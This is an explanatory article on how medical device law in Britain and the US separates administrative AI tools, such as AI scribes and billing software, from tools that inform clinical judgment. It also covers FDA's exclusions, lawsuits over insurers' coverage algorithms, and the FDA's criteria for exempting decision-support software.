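# The line between administrative AI assistance and substantive professional judgment

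## What turns on calling an AI tool administrative

Doctors, lawyers and accountants split their day between office work and decisions that only they have the training, and usually the licence, to make. Lawmakers in several countries have applied this division to artificial intelligence (AI). They largely leave alone software that books appointments or sends bills, and apply much stricter rules to software that helps diagnose patients. They have drawn the line in most detail in medicine, because medical device law requires regulators to place each new piece of software on one side or the other.

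The AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the patient's record, is one of the hardest products to classify as either administrative help or professional judgment. The trade publication Healthcare Dive cites an American Medical Association survey in which more than one in four physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes and to summarise charts.

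An AI scribe can be described as both a typist and a participant in care. It drafts a note of what the doctor and patient said, which the doctor corrects and signs. In drafting the note, it also selects which of the patient's remarks to keep and puts them into medical language, which determines the version of events that the next doctor will read. A maker can sell the scribe much as it would sell a word processor if a regulator considers it a typist, but may first have to show that it is safe if the regulator considers it a participant in care.

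### How an AI scribe works

Products differ, but usually a speech recognition program first converts the recording into text by estimating the most probable words. Next, or at the same time, a program groups stretches of the recording by voice and labels each with its speaker, such as the doctor, the patient or a daughter who came along. The labels matter because "I stopped the tablets" is a different fact depending on who said it. A large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, then follows the vendor's layout instructions to rewrite the labelled transcript as a note under headings such as history, examination and plan. Finally, the clinician reviews, revises and signs the draft, which makes the note the clinician's own statement. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, 2025) includes review, revision and approval by the clinician in its basic description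 of the technology.

Most of the difficulty comes from the software's rewriting of what patients say. Suppose a patient says, "I get a bit tight across here on the stairs, and I've been off those water tablets since, oh, Easter." The draft might read: "Exertional chest tightness. Stopped diuretic in April." The note is good and probably correct, but the microphone could not record where the patient pointed, so "chest" is a guess. "Exertional" makes a doctor think of the heart, and "April" may be wrong because Easter sometimes falls in March. A human typist might have made the same changes, or might have asked. Jennifer Geetter, a lawyer whom Healthcare Dive interviewed, says of scribes in general that a person would be comfortable raising a question, while the software resolves the ambiguity and gives no sign that there was one. The software will also produce two different notes if it is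 run twice on the same visit.

Leung reviews evaluations that found wrong information, omissions and hallucinations (invented content with no basis in the conversation). Healthcare Dive describes a 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which human graders compared primary care notes from 11 commercial scribes with notes by 18 clinicians. The AI notes scored lower in all ten quality domains, with the widest gaps in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. These results bear on how good the tools are, but they don't settle whether the tools are administrative, because a tool can do administrative work badly.

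"Scribe" also covers a range of products. Leung borrows a three-stage scheme from Coiera and colleagues. In the first stage, people write the notes with aids such as dictation and templates. In the second, people and software share the work. In the third, software does the documentation and asks for human input only in exceptional cases. Leung judged in 2025 that health care had moved firmly into the second stage over the previous three years. The word "administrative" easily fits dictation but is harder to apply to software in the third stage.

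### What professional judgment is

Deciding whether a scribe takes part in professional work requires an account of that work. The standard account in sociology is Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988), a comparative history of the professions in England, France and America. Abbott defined professions as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases", and *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status*, a study of nurse prescribing, later adopted his wording. Their knowledge allows them to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it", a phrase of Abbott's quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people. Abbott called these activities diagnosis, inference and treatment. In his theory, an academic branch of the profession develops the abstract knowledge and practitioners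 apply it to individual cases, as Jappe, Pithan and Heinze (2018) explain in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*

Inference is the least familiar of these terms. *Integrating care for neurodevelopmental disorders by unpacking control*, a study of Swedish clinics, describes it as a "middle game" that professionals play when the step from diagnosis to treatment is not obvious. An engineer repairing a broken bridge, for example, makes new calculations for that bridge instead of reusing the blueprint from her last repair.

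Professional judgment is the reasoning a trained person uses to apply general knowledge to a particular case when no existing rule determines what the case is or what to do about it. The person must also be accountable for the result. That requirement comes from licensing and malpractice law, and the rest of the definition comes from Abbott.

Clerical work handles the same information as professional work but decides nothing about the case. A secretary who types "suspected asthma" from a dictated tape makes no judgment about whether the patient has asthma. Following a rule differs from clerical work because it can change what happens to the patient. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, describe written protocols under which nurses supply named medicines to a defined group of patients. They do not count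 this as independent prescribing, and in Abbott's terms they place intellectual control with the team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses that wrote the protocol. The nurse still uses some judgment in assessing whether a particular patient needs the medicine.

The boundary between judgment and clerical work also moves. A review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, recounts his example of librarianship. Cataloguing began as an esoteric skill but passed to a lower, clerical layer of the occupation once librarians had codified it. The Swedish study suggests the same danger in medicine, where psychiatrists who routinely prescribe stimulants after a shallow examination weaken their own claim that the task needs a psychiatrist.

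Older software fits this history, since programmers could automate only the steps that professionals had already spelled out. Machine learning, which learns patterns from data, does not. Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring (2024), in *Accommodating Machine Learning Algorithms in Professional Service Firms*, studied accountants and lawyers in England through 80 interviews and more than 800 media documents from 2018 to 2020. Algorithms in their study assessed risks to inform audits and interpreted unstructured legal documents, though nobody had first reduced those tasks to rules. Similarly, no clinician wrote down the steps by which the language model in a scribe turns "tight across here" into "chest tightness". So one cannot sort AI tools by assuming that software follows rules and people do the interpreting.

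The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, denies that software can take over professional judgment. He is responding to business theorists such as Clayton Christensen, who hold that most doctors, most of the time, are matching symptoms to the best treatment. Pasquale replies that professionals weigh facts and values together, and that no series of steps can replace this, even if the steps are machine-learned. For example, whether an orthopaedic patient should live with a slight ache, take a drug or do physical therapy has no agreed answer for a program to optimise. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* takes a related objection from Pakarinen and Huising, that expertise is not a bounded thing that can be codified and separated from its social setting. If that is right, the same task might be clerical in one clinic and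 part of the doctor's thinking in another.

These are serious arguments against replacing professionals, but they are less useful for deciding whether an AI scribe is administrative. Even a tool that has no judgment can influence the judgment of the doctor who reads its note.

### Medical devices and intended purpose

Device law avoids the philosophical question by looking at the purpose the maker intends for a product. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), covers AI scribes, which British documents call ambient voice technology, in its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Such guidance is generally advisory, but its definitions come from binding regulations of 2002. A medical device is any instrument, software or other article intended for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease, with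 similar wording for injuries.

A product's intended purpose is what its maker says and shows it is for. Regulators read it from the label, the instructions for use and promotional material, including websites, advertisements and sales presentations. US law has a close equivalent, "intended use", and a US statute excludes some administrative software from the device category. The setting does not decide whether software is a device. For example, software that reproduces a medical textbook on screen is not a device, even if a doctor consults it to make a diagnosis. Including a large language model does not decide it either. Printing "this product is not for diagnosis" on the box does not change the intended purpose if the maker's sales material makes or implies medical claims.

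A pair of examples in the MHRA's guidance shows how far this goes. One scribe summarises a consultation for the clinician to check, edit and save, and its maker claims nothing more. It is not a medical device. Another scribe is identical in function, but its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". That one is a device. (Whether the MHRA is right to call the plain summary administrative is a matter on which regulators differ.)

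The test must also cover software that does things its maker never planned, such as a language model that adds a diagnosis nobody asked for. According to the MHRA, such unintended output does not in itself give the product a new intended purpose, but makers should design their systems to behave consistently with the stated purpose and consider what a reasonable user would expect from how they present the product.

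### What device status brings, and who carries the risk without it

If an AI tool counts as a medical device, its maker has duties before and after sale, and how heavy they are depends on the device's risk class. In Britain and the European Union, makers generally certify devices in the lowest class, Class I, themselves, but an outside body must certify devices in the next class, Class IIa, before they go on the market. The MHRA's example of a Class IIa scribe calculates the probability that a patient has a disease, and its maker intends clinicians to rely on that figure when choosing treatment. In either class, the maker must gather evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed.

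A quality system is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and changing a product and for handling complaints about it. For a scribe, this would mean testing a new language model before the vendor switches to it, and keeping the results. Incident reporting rules require the maker to tell the regulator when a device may have contributed to a death or serious harm. A hospital that finds one missing allergy in a note will probably blame a hurried doctor, but a regulator with forty such reports can see that the fault lies in the software.

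When an AI tool is a medical device, the clinician is still responsible for the patient's care, but the manufacturer answers to a regulator for the tool's design. The MHRA expects manufacturers to remove hazards through design or build in protection before relying on warnings.

When a tool is not a medical device, most of the testing and monitoring that a device maker would have to do passes to the buyer. The MHRA excludes such products from its guidance, advises health care users to consider what information and practices they need to use them safely, and refers them to separate guidance from NHS England. Contracts, data protection rules and ordinary liability still apply to the maker, but experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive say clinicians are ultimately responsible for errors in their notes, whether or not AI wrote them. The experts recommend that hospitals run pilots, approve products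 centrally, audit notes continually and retrain staff after each update.

Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Healthcare Dive that there are no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, but that such suits take a long time to surface. Leung relays a concern that nobody systematically collects data on how many clinical errors result from the use of scribes. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that AI scribes are safe.

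Makers have reason to label their tools modestly, because administrative status is cheaper and quicker to obtain, but bold medical claims in advertising help sell them. Labels and advertising together establish a tool's intended purpose, so a change in marketing can alter its regulatory position even if the software stays the same.

### Three tests of a stable line

A line with these consequences needs to be stable, and there are three separate ways to check whether it is.

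The line passes the agreement test if two informed people, looking at the same product and documents, would put the product on the same side. Hard cases at the margin are tolerable, as in any area of law, but regular disagreement about common products is a failure because a maker, a hospital and a regulator will each act on a different view of who is responsible.

The update test is whether the classification stays correct as the product changes. A scribe that a hospital buys in spring may be suggesting follow-up tests by autumn, through the same icon on the same screen. The MHRA warns that makers can rapidly add more complex uses to the flexible technology behind these products, and tells them to reassess their position under device law with every change. The line between administrative assistance and professional judgment fails this test if a product can cross it unnoticed and keep its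 old label.

The risk test is whether tools on the strict side of the line endanger patients more than tools on the lenient side. The MHRA's twin scribes are a problem here because they run the same way, so either could drop a patient's blood thinner from the note, yet only one is a device. A defender of classifying tools by intended purpose can answer that a doctor who has read that a summary guides treatment will rely on it more and check it less. That is plausible, but then the danger depends partly on how people use the tool, which a label does not record.

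The tests can also conflict. A rule that exempted word-for-word transcripts and regulated everything else would be easy to apply consistently, but it would treat a harmless formatting aid as severely as a diagnostic program. Judging each product by its actual danger would track risk closely, but informed people would disagree about almost every product.

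## Administrative support as device law defines it

The U.S. Congress drew part of this line in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016. The act removed five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, has no ordinary authority over them. Three of the five cover work that most people would call clerical: administrative support of a health care facility (exclusion A), electronic patient records (exclusion C), and the storage and display of test results and other device data (exclusion D). Exclusion B covers wellness apps such as calorie counters, and exclusion E covers some decision support software. All five are in section 520(o)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in title 21 of the U.S. Code.

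The exclusions apply to functions, and one product can have several functions. If a hospital program both books scans and looks for tumours in them, FDA cannot regulate the booking but may regulate the tumour detection. When FDA reviews the tumour detection, it may consider how the booking function affects it, for example whether a booking error could attach a scan to the wrong patient.

### The list of administrative functions

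Exclusion (A) gives examples of administrative support but does not define it. The examples are billing, claims and financial records, appointment schedules, admissions, practice and inventory management, business analytics, information about patient populations, population health management, laboratory workflow, predictions of future use or cost-effectiveness from past claims, and "determination of health benefit eligibility". Because the word "including" introduces the list, other functions can also qualify, but whether an unlisted function does has to be judged by its resemblance to the examples.

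No single principle explains these examples. Some involve analysis, such as business analytics and predictions from claims data. Others, such as appointments, admissions and benefit eligibility, concern particular patients. They aren't all harmless either, since a pharmacy inventory program that miscounts can leave a ward without a drug.

The examples share mainly a regulatory history, since Congress in 2016 largely codified what regulators were already leaving alone. FDA wrote in its guidance on the Act, *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019), that it had not historically considered most of these functions to be devices. About three weeks after the Act became law, the device lawyers Shapiro and Newberger called the category "obviously not medical devices" in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017).

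Such a list works well for the software Congress had in mind, such as billing programs, which are easy to classify. It helps much less with newer tools. The Act requires a government report every two years on the benefits and risks of excluded software, and FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) discusses, under administrative support, generative AI that drafts replies to patients' messages. A study submitted by a member of the public found that the drafts made physicians spend longer reading messages and send longer replies, with no effect on reply time. The commenter thought the software needed better reasoning about when to recommend a clinic visit, but deciding which messages call for a visit is close to triage, which clinics normally give to a nurse. FDA cautions that a product included in the report may still have device functions, so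 the legal status of these drafting tools remains open.

### Patient records and the ban on interpretation

Exclusion (C) covers software functions that transfer, store, convert or display the electronic equivalent of a paper chart, if they meet three conditions. Health care professionals, or people working under their supervision, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must be part of health information technology certified under a voluntary federal programme. The function must not be intended to "interpret or analyze" the records to diagnose, prevent or treat disease.

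FDA has in effect suspended the certification condition. In the 2019 guidance, it announced that for now it did not intend to enforce device requirements against uncertified record functions that meet the other two conditions. Because this is enforcement discretion, the uncertified software is still legally a device, and FDA could reverse the policy without Congress. Record apps that patients run for themselves need no certification because they have no medical purpose and so fall outside the device definition.

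The ban on interpretation matters most, and the guidance shows how FDA applied it to real examples. To keep an app for health professionals among its examples of non-devices, FDA changed "assessing" to "documenting" in the description "assessing the need for immunization". It replaced "track" with "record" for an app that people with asthma use to log their inhaler use and attacks. For apps that store blood pressure or glucose readings, it made the same change and also dropped "trend". An app that lists readings keeps a record, while one that works out whether they are getting worse may do more than that.

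This gives makers a usable vocabulary, but it also means that a product's status can depend on which verb its maker chooses to describe it. FDA placed an app that records the conversation between clinician and patient, and sends the recording to the patient, among the non-devices. That is easy to accept because the listener does all the interpreting. An AI scribe that turns "tight across here" into "exertional chest tightness" fits less easily under "convert formats", because it interprets what the patient said.

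A doctor's written description of a wound or skin lesion is only a record, but an app that uses a phone's camera to send a picture of it to another clinician is a device function, even if nobody has analysed the picture. FDA thinks such apps go beyond what a paper chart does, though it chooses not to enforce the rules against them.

### The laboratory flag

Exclusion (D) covers software that transfers, stores, converts or displays laboratory results and other device data, together with professionals' findings about them and general background information about the test. It does not cover a function intended to interpret or analyse the data. This condition is stricter than the one for patient records, which rules out analysis only when it serves a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Exclusion (A) has no such condition, so a tool may analyse data to any extent, provided that it is in fact administrative.

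Shapiro and Newberger explain that FDA used to regulate laboratory information systems, the databases that hold test results, as Class I devices. The systems needed no review before sale, but their makers had to follow the quality system rules. The Act removed all device requirements for storing and displaying results, and FDA amended its classification regulations to match in 2021.

FDA still regulates laboratory systems that analyse a result in order to notify someone that it is out of range. It treats this common feature as a device function and repeats the rule in *Step 2* of its online questionnaire for software makers. Suppose a blood test shows potassium of 6.1 millimoles per litre, when the typical adult range is about 3.5 to 5.0. Software that stores the number and shows it to the doctor is unregulated. Printing the normal range beside it is probably unregulated too, since exclusion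 (D) allows background information about the test. Software that compares the result with the range and turns it red is performing a device function.

Drawing the line here makes more sense in terms of risk than in terms of how much thinking a task takes. Comparing 6.1 with 5.0 is simple enough for a child, while the claims predictions on the administrative list may need a statistical model. But a doctor working through sixty results at the end of the day looks first at those flagged in red and may assume one in black is normal, so a missing flag can do more harm than having no flagging system at all.

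For the same reason, FDA kept alarms, alerts and software that ranks intensive care patients by clinical status outside exclusion (D), and dropped its 2017 draft's examples of alarms and flags from the final version. Some of these functions may still avoid regulation by qualifying as decision support. The administrative list fits this reasoning less well, because it includes "laboratory workflow", and a workflow program that sends an urgent sample to the back of the queue could delay the same potassium result by hours.

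Makers disagree about exclusion (D) even for software that does no analysis. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) describes companies selling nearly identical programs that collect home readings, such as those from blood pressure cuffs, and pass them to a clinician. The programs neither analyse the readings nor produce alerts, yet some of the companies treat theirs as an excluded display function and others as a device. This is a plain failure of the agreement test for a common product, and the companies that register their programs as devices bear costs that their competitors avoid.

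### Insurers' software and eligibility for benefits

The hardest item on the administrative list is "determination of health benefit eligibility". In a hospital, it most naturally means checking whether a patient's policy is active, whether it covers physiotherapy, and how many sessions are left. These are clerical questions with definite answers. Insurers also ask whether a particular patient still needs inpatient rehabilitation, which they call a question of medical necessity. Answering it requires applying medical knowledge to an individual case. Both kinds of question lead to a decision about payment, and a patient who can't pay often goes without the care.

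The wording of exclusion (A) doesn't clearly cover the insurer's question. It applies to support of "a health care facility", and an insurer ordinarily isn't one. Eligibility is also narrower than medical necessity. Even outside the exclusion, the software would be a device only if it had a medical purpose, and insurers can reply that theirs is intended for deciding what to pay.

In practice, FDA usually does not review such software. The law professor Jennifer Oliva has argued in several pieces that it should. According to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025), she holds that FDA already has the authority to review these algorithms. A later account in the same publication, *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, adds that FDA could otherwise read "intended use" to include acting as a gatekeeper to treatment, or Congress could amend the device definition.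 Sirbu, Morley and Floridi also propose FDA oversight of insurers' AI, in an abstract reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2024).

An amendment looks like the most secure of Oliva's routes. Congress listed eligibility checks as administrative, so anyone who adopts a gatekeeper reading would have to explain why a hospital's own check still counts as administrative when it can also keep a patient from treatment. In *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage*, written for general readers, Oliva also raises the possibility that the device definition would have to change first.

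The dispute has gone to court under other bodies of law. Oliva's slides for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) distinguish insurers' reviews before treatment, during treatment, and after a claim arrives. Two lawsuits concern nH Predict, which insurers allegedly used to review care during treatment, and a third concerns a program for reviewing claims.

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with a database of about six million others and produces an expected number of days, as the insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The tool's maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid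 for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

The widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to all denials. It does suggest that many denials were wrong, and because so few patients appealed, few ever found out whether theirs was. Potter gives broader figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the federal Medicare programme funds for older and disabled people. In 2023 those plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval, patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

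Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the surviving claims in the Minnesota case depend on whether UnitedHealthcare followed its insurance documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that nH Predict replaced those people, not that it is a medical device or even that it is inaccurate.

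Evidence of how staff used the tool may matter more than evidence of its design. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, with possible discipline for employees who missed it. If that is right, a clinician could have signed every decision and still had little freedom to disagree with the software. In March 2026 the court ruled on the plaintiffs' demand for internal records (*Order*, 2026). Law360's case page for *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* reports that UnitedHealth must disclose records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' clinical judgment.

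Humana faces a similar suit in Louisville, Kentucky, over the same tool. In the parties' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint plan for exchanging evidence, Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" and maintains that physician medical directors made every adverse decision individually, using only Medicare's coverage criteria. This is the simplest form of the administrative defence, in which the software only supplies information and a doctor makes the decision.

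The third case concerns PxDx, which Cigna used to match procedures with diagnoses on incoming claims. The plaintiffs allege that it let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second, although California law required individual examination. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims as filed too late and agreed that three named plaintiffs lacked standing to allege that PxDx had denied their treatment, but let part of the case proceed. The ruling points to a practical difficulty for patients, who seldom know whether a program played any part in the denial of their claims.

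None of the three cases had reached trial by late 2026. In Minnesota, under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, and the case is expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. The Humana plaintiffs told their court in May that they needed more time to seek class certification, according to its July *Order* (2026). In August the parties in the Cigna case filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

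Insurance regulators have so far concentrated on who makes the decision. In April 2023 Medicare's administrators issued a rule that lets Medicare Advantage plans use algorithms only if each decision reflects the individual patient's situation, a qualified clinician reviews it, and the plan publishes its internal criteria. A second rule, from February 2024, requires faster answers, clearer refusal notices and electronic exchange of requests. The new deadlines took effect in January 2026, and most of the electronic requirements take effect in January 2027. According to The Regulatory Review, Oliva objects that the 2023 rule leaves open how much independence a reviewer needs to overrule the model. Medicare's rules do not apply to employers' health plans, which covered 60.4% of Americans under 65 in 2023.

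California went further in 2024 with Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025. Under the law, software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. Any tool that assists them must consider the patient's own history and not rely solely on group data. The law applies to state-regulated insurers. Federal law governs the plans of employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so the state law largely doesn't cover them.

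These rules let an insurer use almost any software and attach the duty to the human decision. This avoids disputes over whether the tool is administrative, but the rules' effect then depends on whether the clinician really makes the decision. Checking for a signature is easy, but finding out whether the person who signed could have said no requires internal records like those the Minnesota plaintiffs had to go to court to obtain.

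### How excluded software can become a device again

Congress kept software that meets the criteria for Class III, the highest-risk class of American devices, subject to regulation even if it fits one of the exclusions. Broadly, these criteria cover products for which the ordinary controls on lower-risk devices can't give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and which sustain life, are substantially important in preventing harm to health, or pose a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Scheduling programs will rarely come close to meeting these criteria.

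The other route is a formal order under section 520(o)(3). FDA must first find that use of the function would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far the function is meant to support clinical judgment, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of its output, and who will use the software and where. FDA then publishes the finding, its evidence and a proposed order in the Federal Register, and allows at least 30 days for comment before finalizing or withdrawing the order.

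These factors come much closer to measuring risk than the exclusions do. But Congress extended the power only to exclusions (C), (D) and (E), leaving out administrative support and wellness software. A footnote in FDA's 2019 guidance describes the power as covering (A) to (D), but the statute prevails over non-binding guidance. So if a hospital's scheduling program began to push sick patients to the back of the queue, FDA could not bring that function back under device regulation by order. It would have to show that the function was no longer administrative support or that it met the Class III criteria. Otherwise, Congress would have to change the law.

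FDA appears never to have used the power. Its December 2024 report lists the four guidances and one rule it had issued to interpret the exclusions, and mentions no order returning a function to regulation. Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (July 2026), a law firm's summary, mentions none either. Both could have left out such an order, though that would be surprising.

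The lack of orders might mean that excluded software is safe, but it might also reflect missing reports. FDA's 2024 report found more benefits than risks, and a single adverse event for administrative software between July 2022 and July 2024. A radiology program failed to send an examination for scheduling when a user opened a second one before saving changes to the first, and nobody reported harm to a patient. FDA acknowledges that such events may be underrepresented, because nobody has to report them for software that isn't a device. An order requires evidence of likely serious harm, and when Congress excluded the software, it also removed the main system for collecting that evidence. FDA asked for comments in July 2026 for its next report, and it still depends on what hospitals, patients and makers choose to send.

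## Supporting a decision and making one: the US decision-support exemption

Exclusion (E) goes further than the other four. Software that qualifies for it may recommend a diagnosis or a drug for a particular patient and still not count as a medical device. Congress in effect tried to separate programs that advise a professional from programs that decide in her place, and it did so with four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E). A software function has to meet all of them:

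1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes readings from the body.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
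4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document with several dozen examples, is the main source on how the agency reads these criteria. The examples aren't binding, but device lawyers study them closely because FDA decides which companies to pursue.

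Under the exemption, a health care professional is anyone a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care. This includes pharmacists, dentists and clinical social workers as well as doctors and nurses. The exemption does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers. FDA's example is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

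### What the software may take in

Criterion 1, on images and signals, preserves FDA's authority over kinds of software it had long regulated, such as programs that measure a nodule on a scan or detect an abnormal rhythm in a heart tracing.

Two of FDA's examples concern blood sugar. One program, which meets the criterion, reads laboratory glucose results and a diagnosis of pre-diabetes from the patient's record, then lists next steps such as more frequent visits or a referral. The other, which does not meet it, analyses the output of a wearable continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes to detect possible low blood sugar and notify the patient's clinician. FDA treats a single laboratory result as information and a stream of readings as a "pattern", meaning multiple, sequential or repeated measurements.

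FDA concedes that there is a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling. Its examples suggest that readings become a pattern somewhere between daily and hourly. Hourly measurements of heart rate and blood oxygen form a pattern, as do repeated readings over 24 hours of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests intravenous fluids can qualify for the exemption. FDA added in January 2026 that separate measurements, such as vital signs taken at different visits, generally do not make a pattern by themselves. Lawyers at the firm Polsinelli thought this did little to clarify when a set of readings becomes a pattern (*Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, National Law Review, 2026).

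Criterion 2 covers medical information that clinicians ordinarily read and discuss, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries and published studies. A program meets this criterion if it uses a radiologist's written report of low bone density and small fractures, along with the patient's age and sex, to list options for follow-up. Examining the image itself and listing possible diagnoses based on the size and shape of an abnormality would not meet the criterion.

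The second of those programs also fails the image criterion. Of the 32 examples of regulated functions in the guidance, 23 fail the information criterion, and all 23 also fail the image and signal criterion. In effect, both criteria depend on whether someone else has already interpreted the raw data. Software may use a radiologist's written description of a scan. It may also use a result from a legally marketed device, so FDA accepts "twelve CAD annotations are present" (CAD is computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan) as medical information. In both cases, a professional or a regulated manufacturer is already responsible for the step from raw data to finding.

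The information criterion has some effect of its own, because the relevance of the data to the patient's care must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed research. Until January 2026, FDA asked whether clinicians would normally discuss the information with each other or with patients. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on a blog by device lawyers, found it unclear what clinicians "normally" discuss and welcomed the change. The criterion matters in practice for machine learning, because a model can find that an obscure entry in the record predicts illness before any clinician has thought to mention it. Under the current wording, that entry could count as medical information, but only after accepted research has established its relevance.

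### Recommending without deciding

Criterion 3, on recommendations, contains the distinction between supporting a decision and making one. In FDA's view, software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a health care decision but must not replace or direct the professional's judgment, so it may not provide "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive".

Software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, and gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments meets the criterion. Software that analyses a patient's record to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sounds an alarm does not. FDA objects that the alarm delivers one conclusion about one patient and that the doctor has to act on it quickly, whereas the list lets her choose among treatments. FDA is not measuring how much the software contributes, since the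 list contains far more advice than the alarm.

Some warnings do qualify for the exemption. FDA includes notices that two drugs interact, that a patient is allergic to a drug, or that a doctor has ordered the same test twice. It also includes software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. Yet a laboratory system that flags the same result performs a device function under exclusion (D). One plausible reason is that the digoxin warning responds to a decision the doctor has already begun to make, and she knows why it appeared.

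Criterion 4, on independent review, concerns what the maker tells the professional. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe, in plain language, the intended users and patients, the input data, the general method, the data behind the method, and the results of studies that tested it. For each patient, the output should also point out missing or unexpected data. FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

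FDA's example of software that qualifies for the exemption lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure. The software identifies the published practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The doctor could, in principle, open the guidelines and reach the same list herself.

In the failing example, software lists follow-up options after a woman's yearly mammogram. Its maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and measured its performance by later cancer detection. The use is not urgent, and the doctor gets a list of options rather than an order. FDA still considers the software a device because the maker has not adequately disclosed which information it takes from the record or the radiologist's report, has not shown that the development and validation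 data were independent of each other, and does not explain which variables most influenced the recommendation.

These are faults in the product's documentation more than in its calculations. A maker could fix the first two with better labelling, without changing the algorithm. The third is harder to fix, since the maker of a complex machine learning model may not be able to say which variables mattered for a given patient. FDA does not exclude such models, and it lists AI among the methods a maker might describe.

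Two drug-ranking programs illustrate the same point. Each ranks FDA-authorised treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for patients similar to the one being treated. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the closest matches, so it is exempt. The depression program does neither, and it also leaves out the warnings from the drugs' labelling, so it is a device. The criterion does not depend on whether a busy doctor would open the reports.

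Makers complained that FDA's earlier disclosure demands were excessive, and Gonzalez and Newberger describe them as "virtually impossible to meet" for companies that also wanted to protect their technology. Since January 2026 FDA has asked for a summary of the "general approach" in as much detail as suits the user, and has advised makers to put the facts most relevant to the decision first, to avoid information overload. This makes the criterion easier to satisfy and probably makes the labelling easier to read, but it also gives a sceptical doctor less to check unless she asks for more.

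### How the reading of one criterion changed

Congress has not altered the recommendation criterion since it passed the Cures Act in 2016, but FDA has revised its reading several times.

FDA published a first draft of its guidance on clinical decision support software in 2017 and a revised draft on 27 September 2019. The 2019 draft included a risk-based policy of enforcement discretion, under which FDA would not have enforced device requirements for some software that might legally be a device. The final guidance of 28 September 2022 dropped that policy and interpreted the exemption itself more strictly. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, various kinds of software that had seemed eligible under the draft no longer were.

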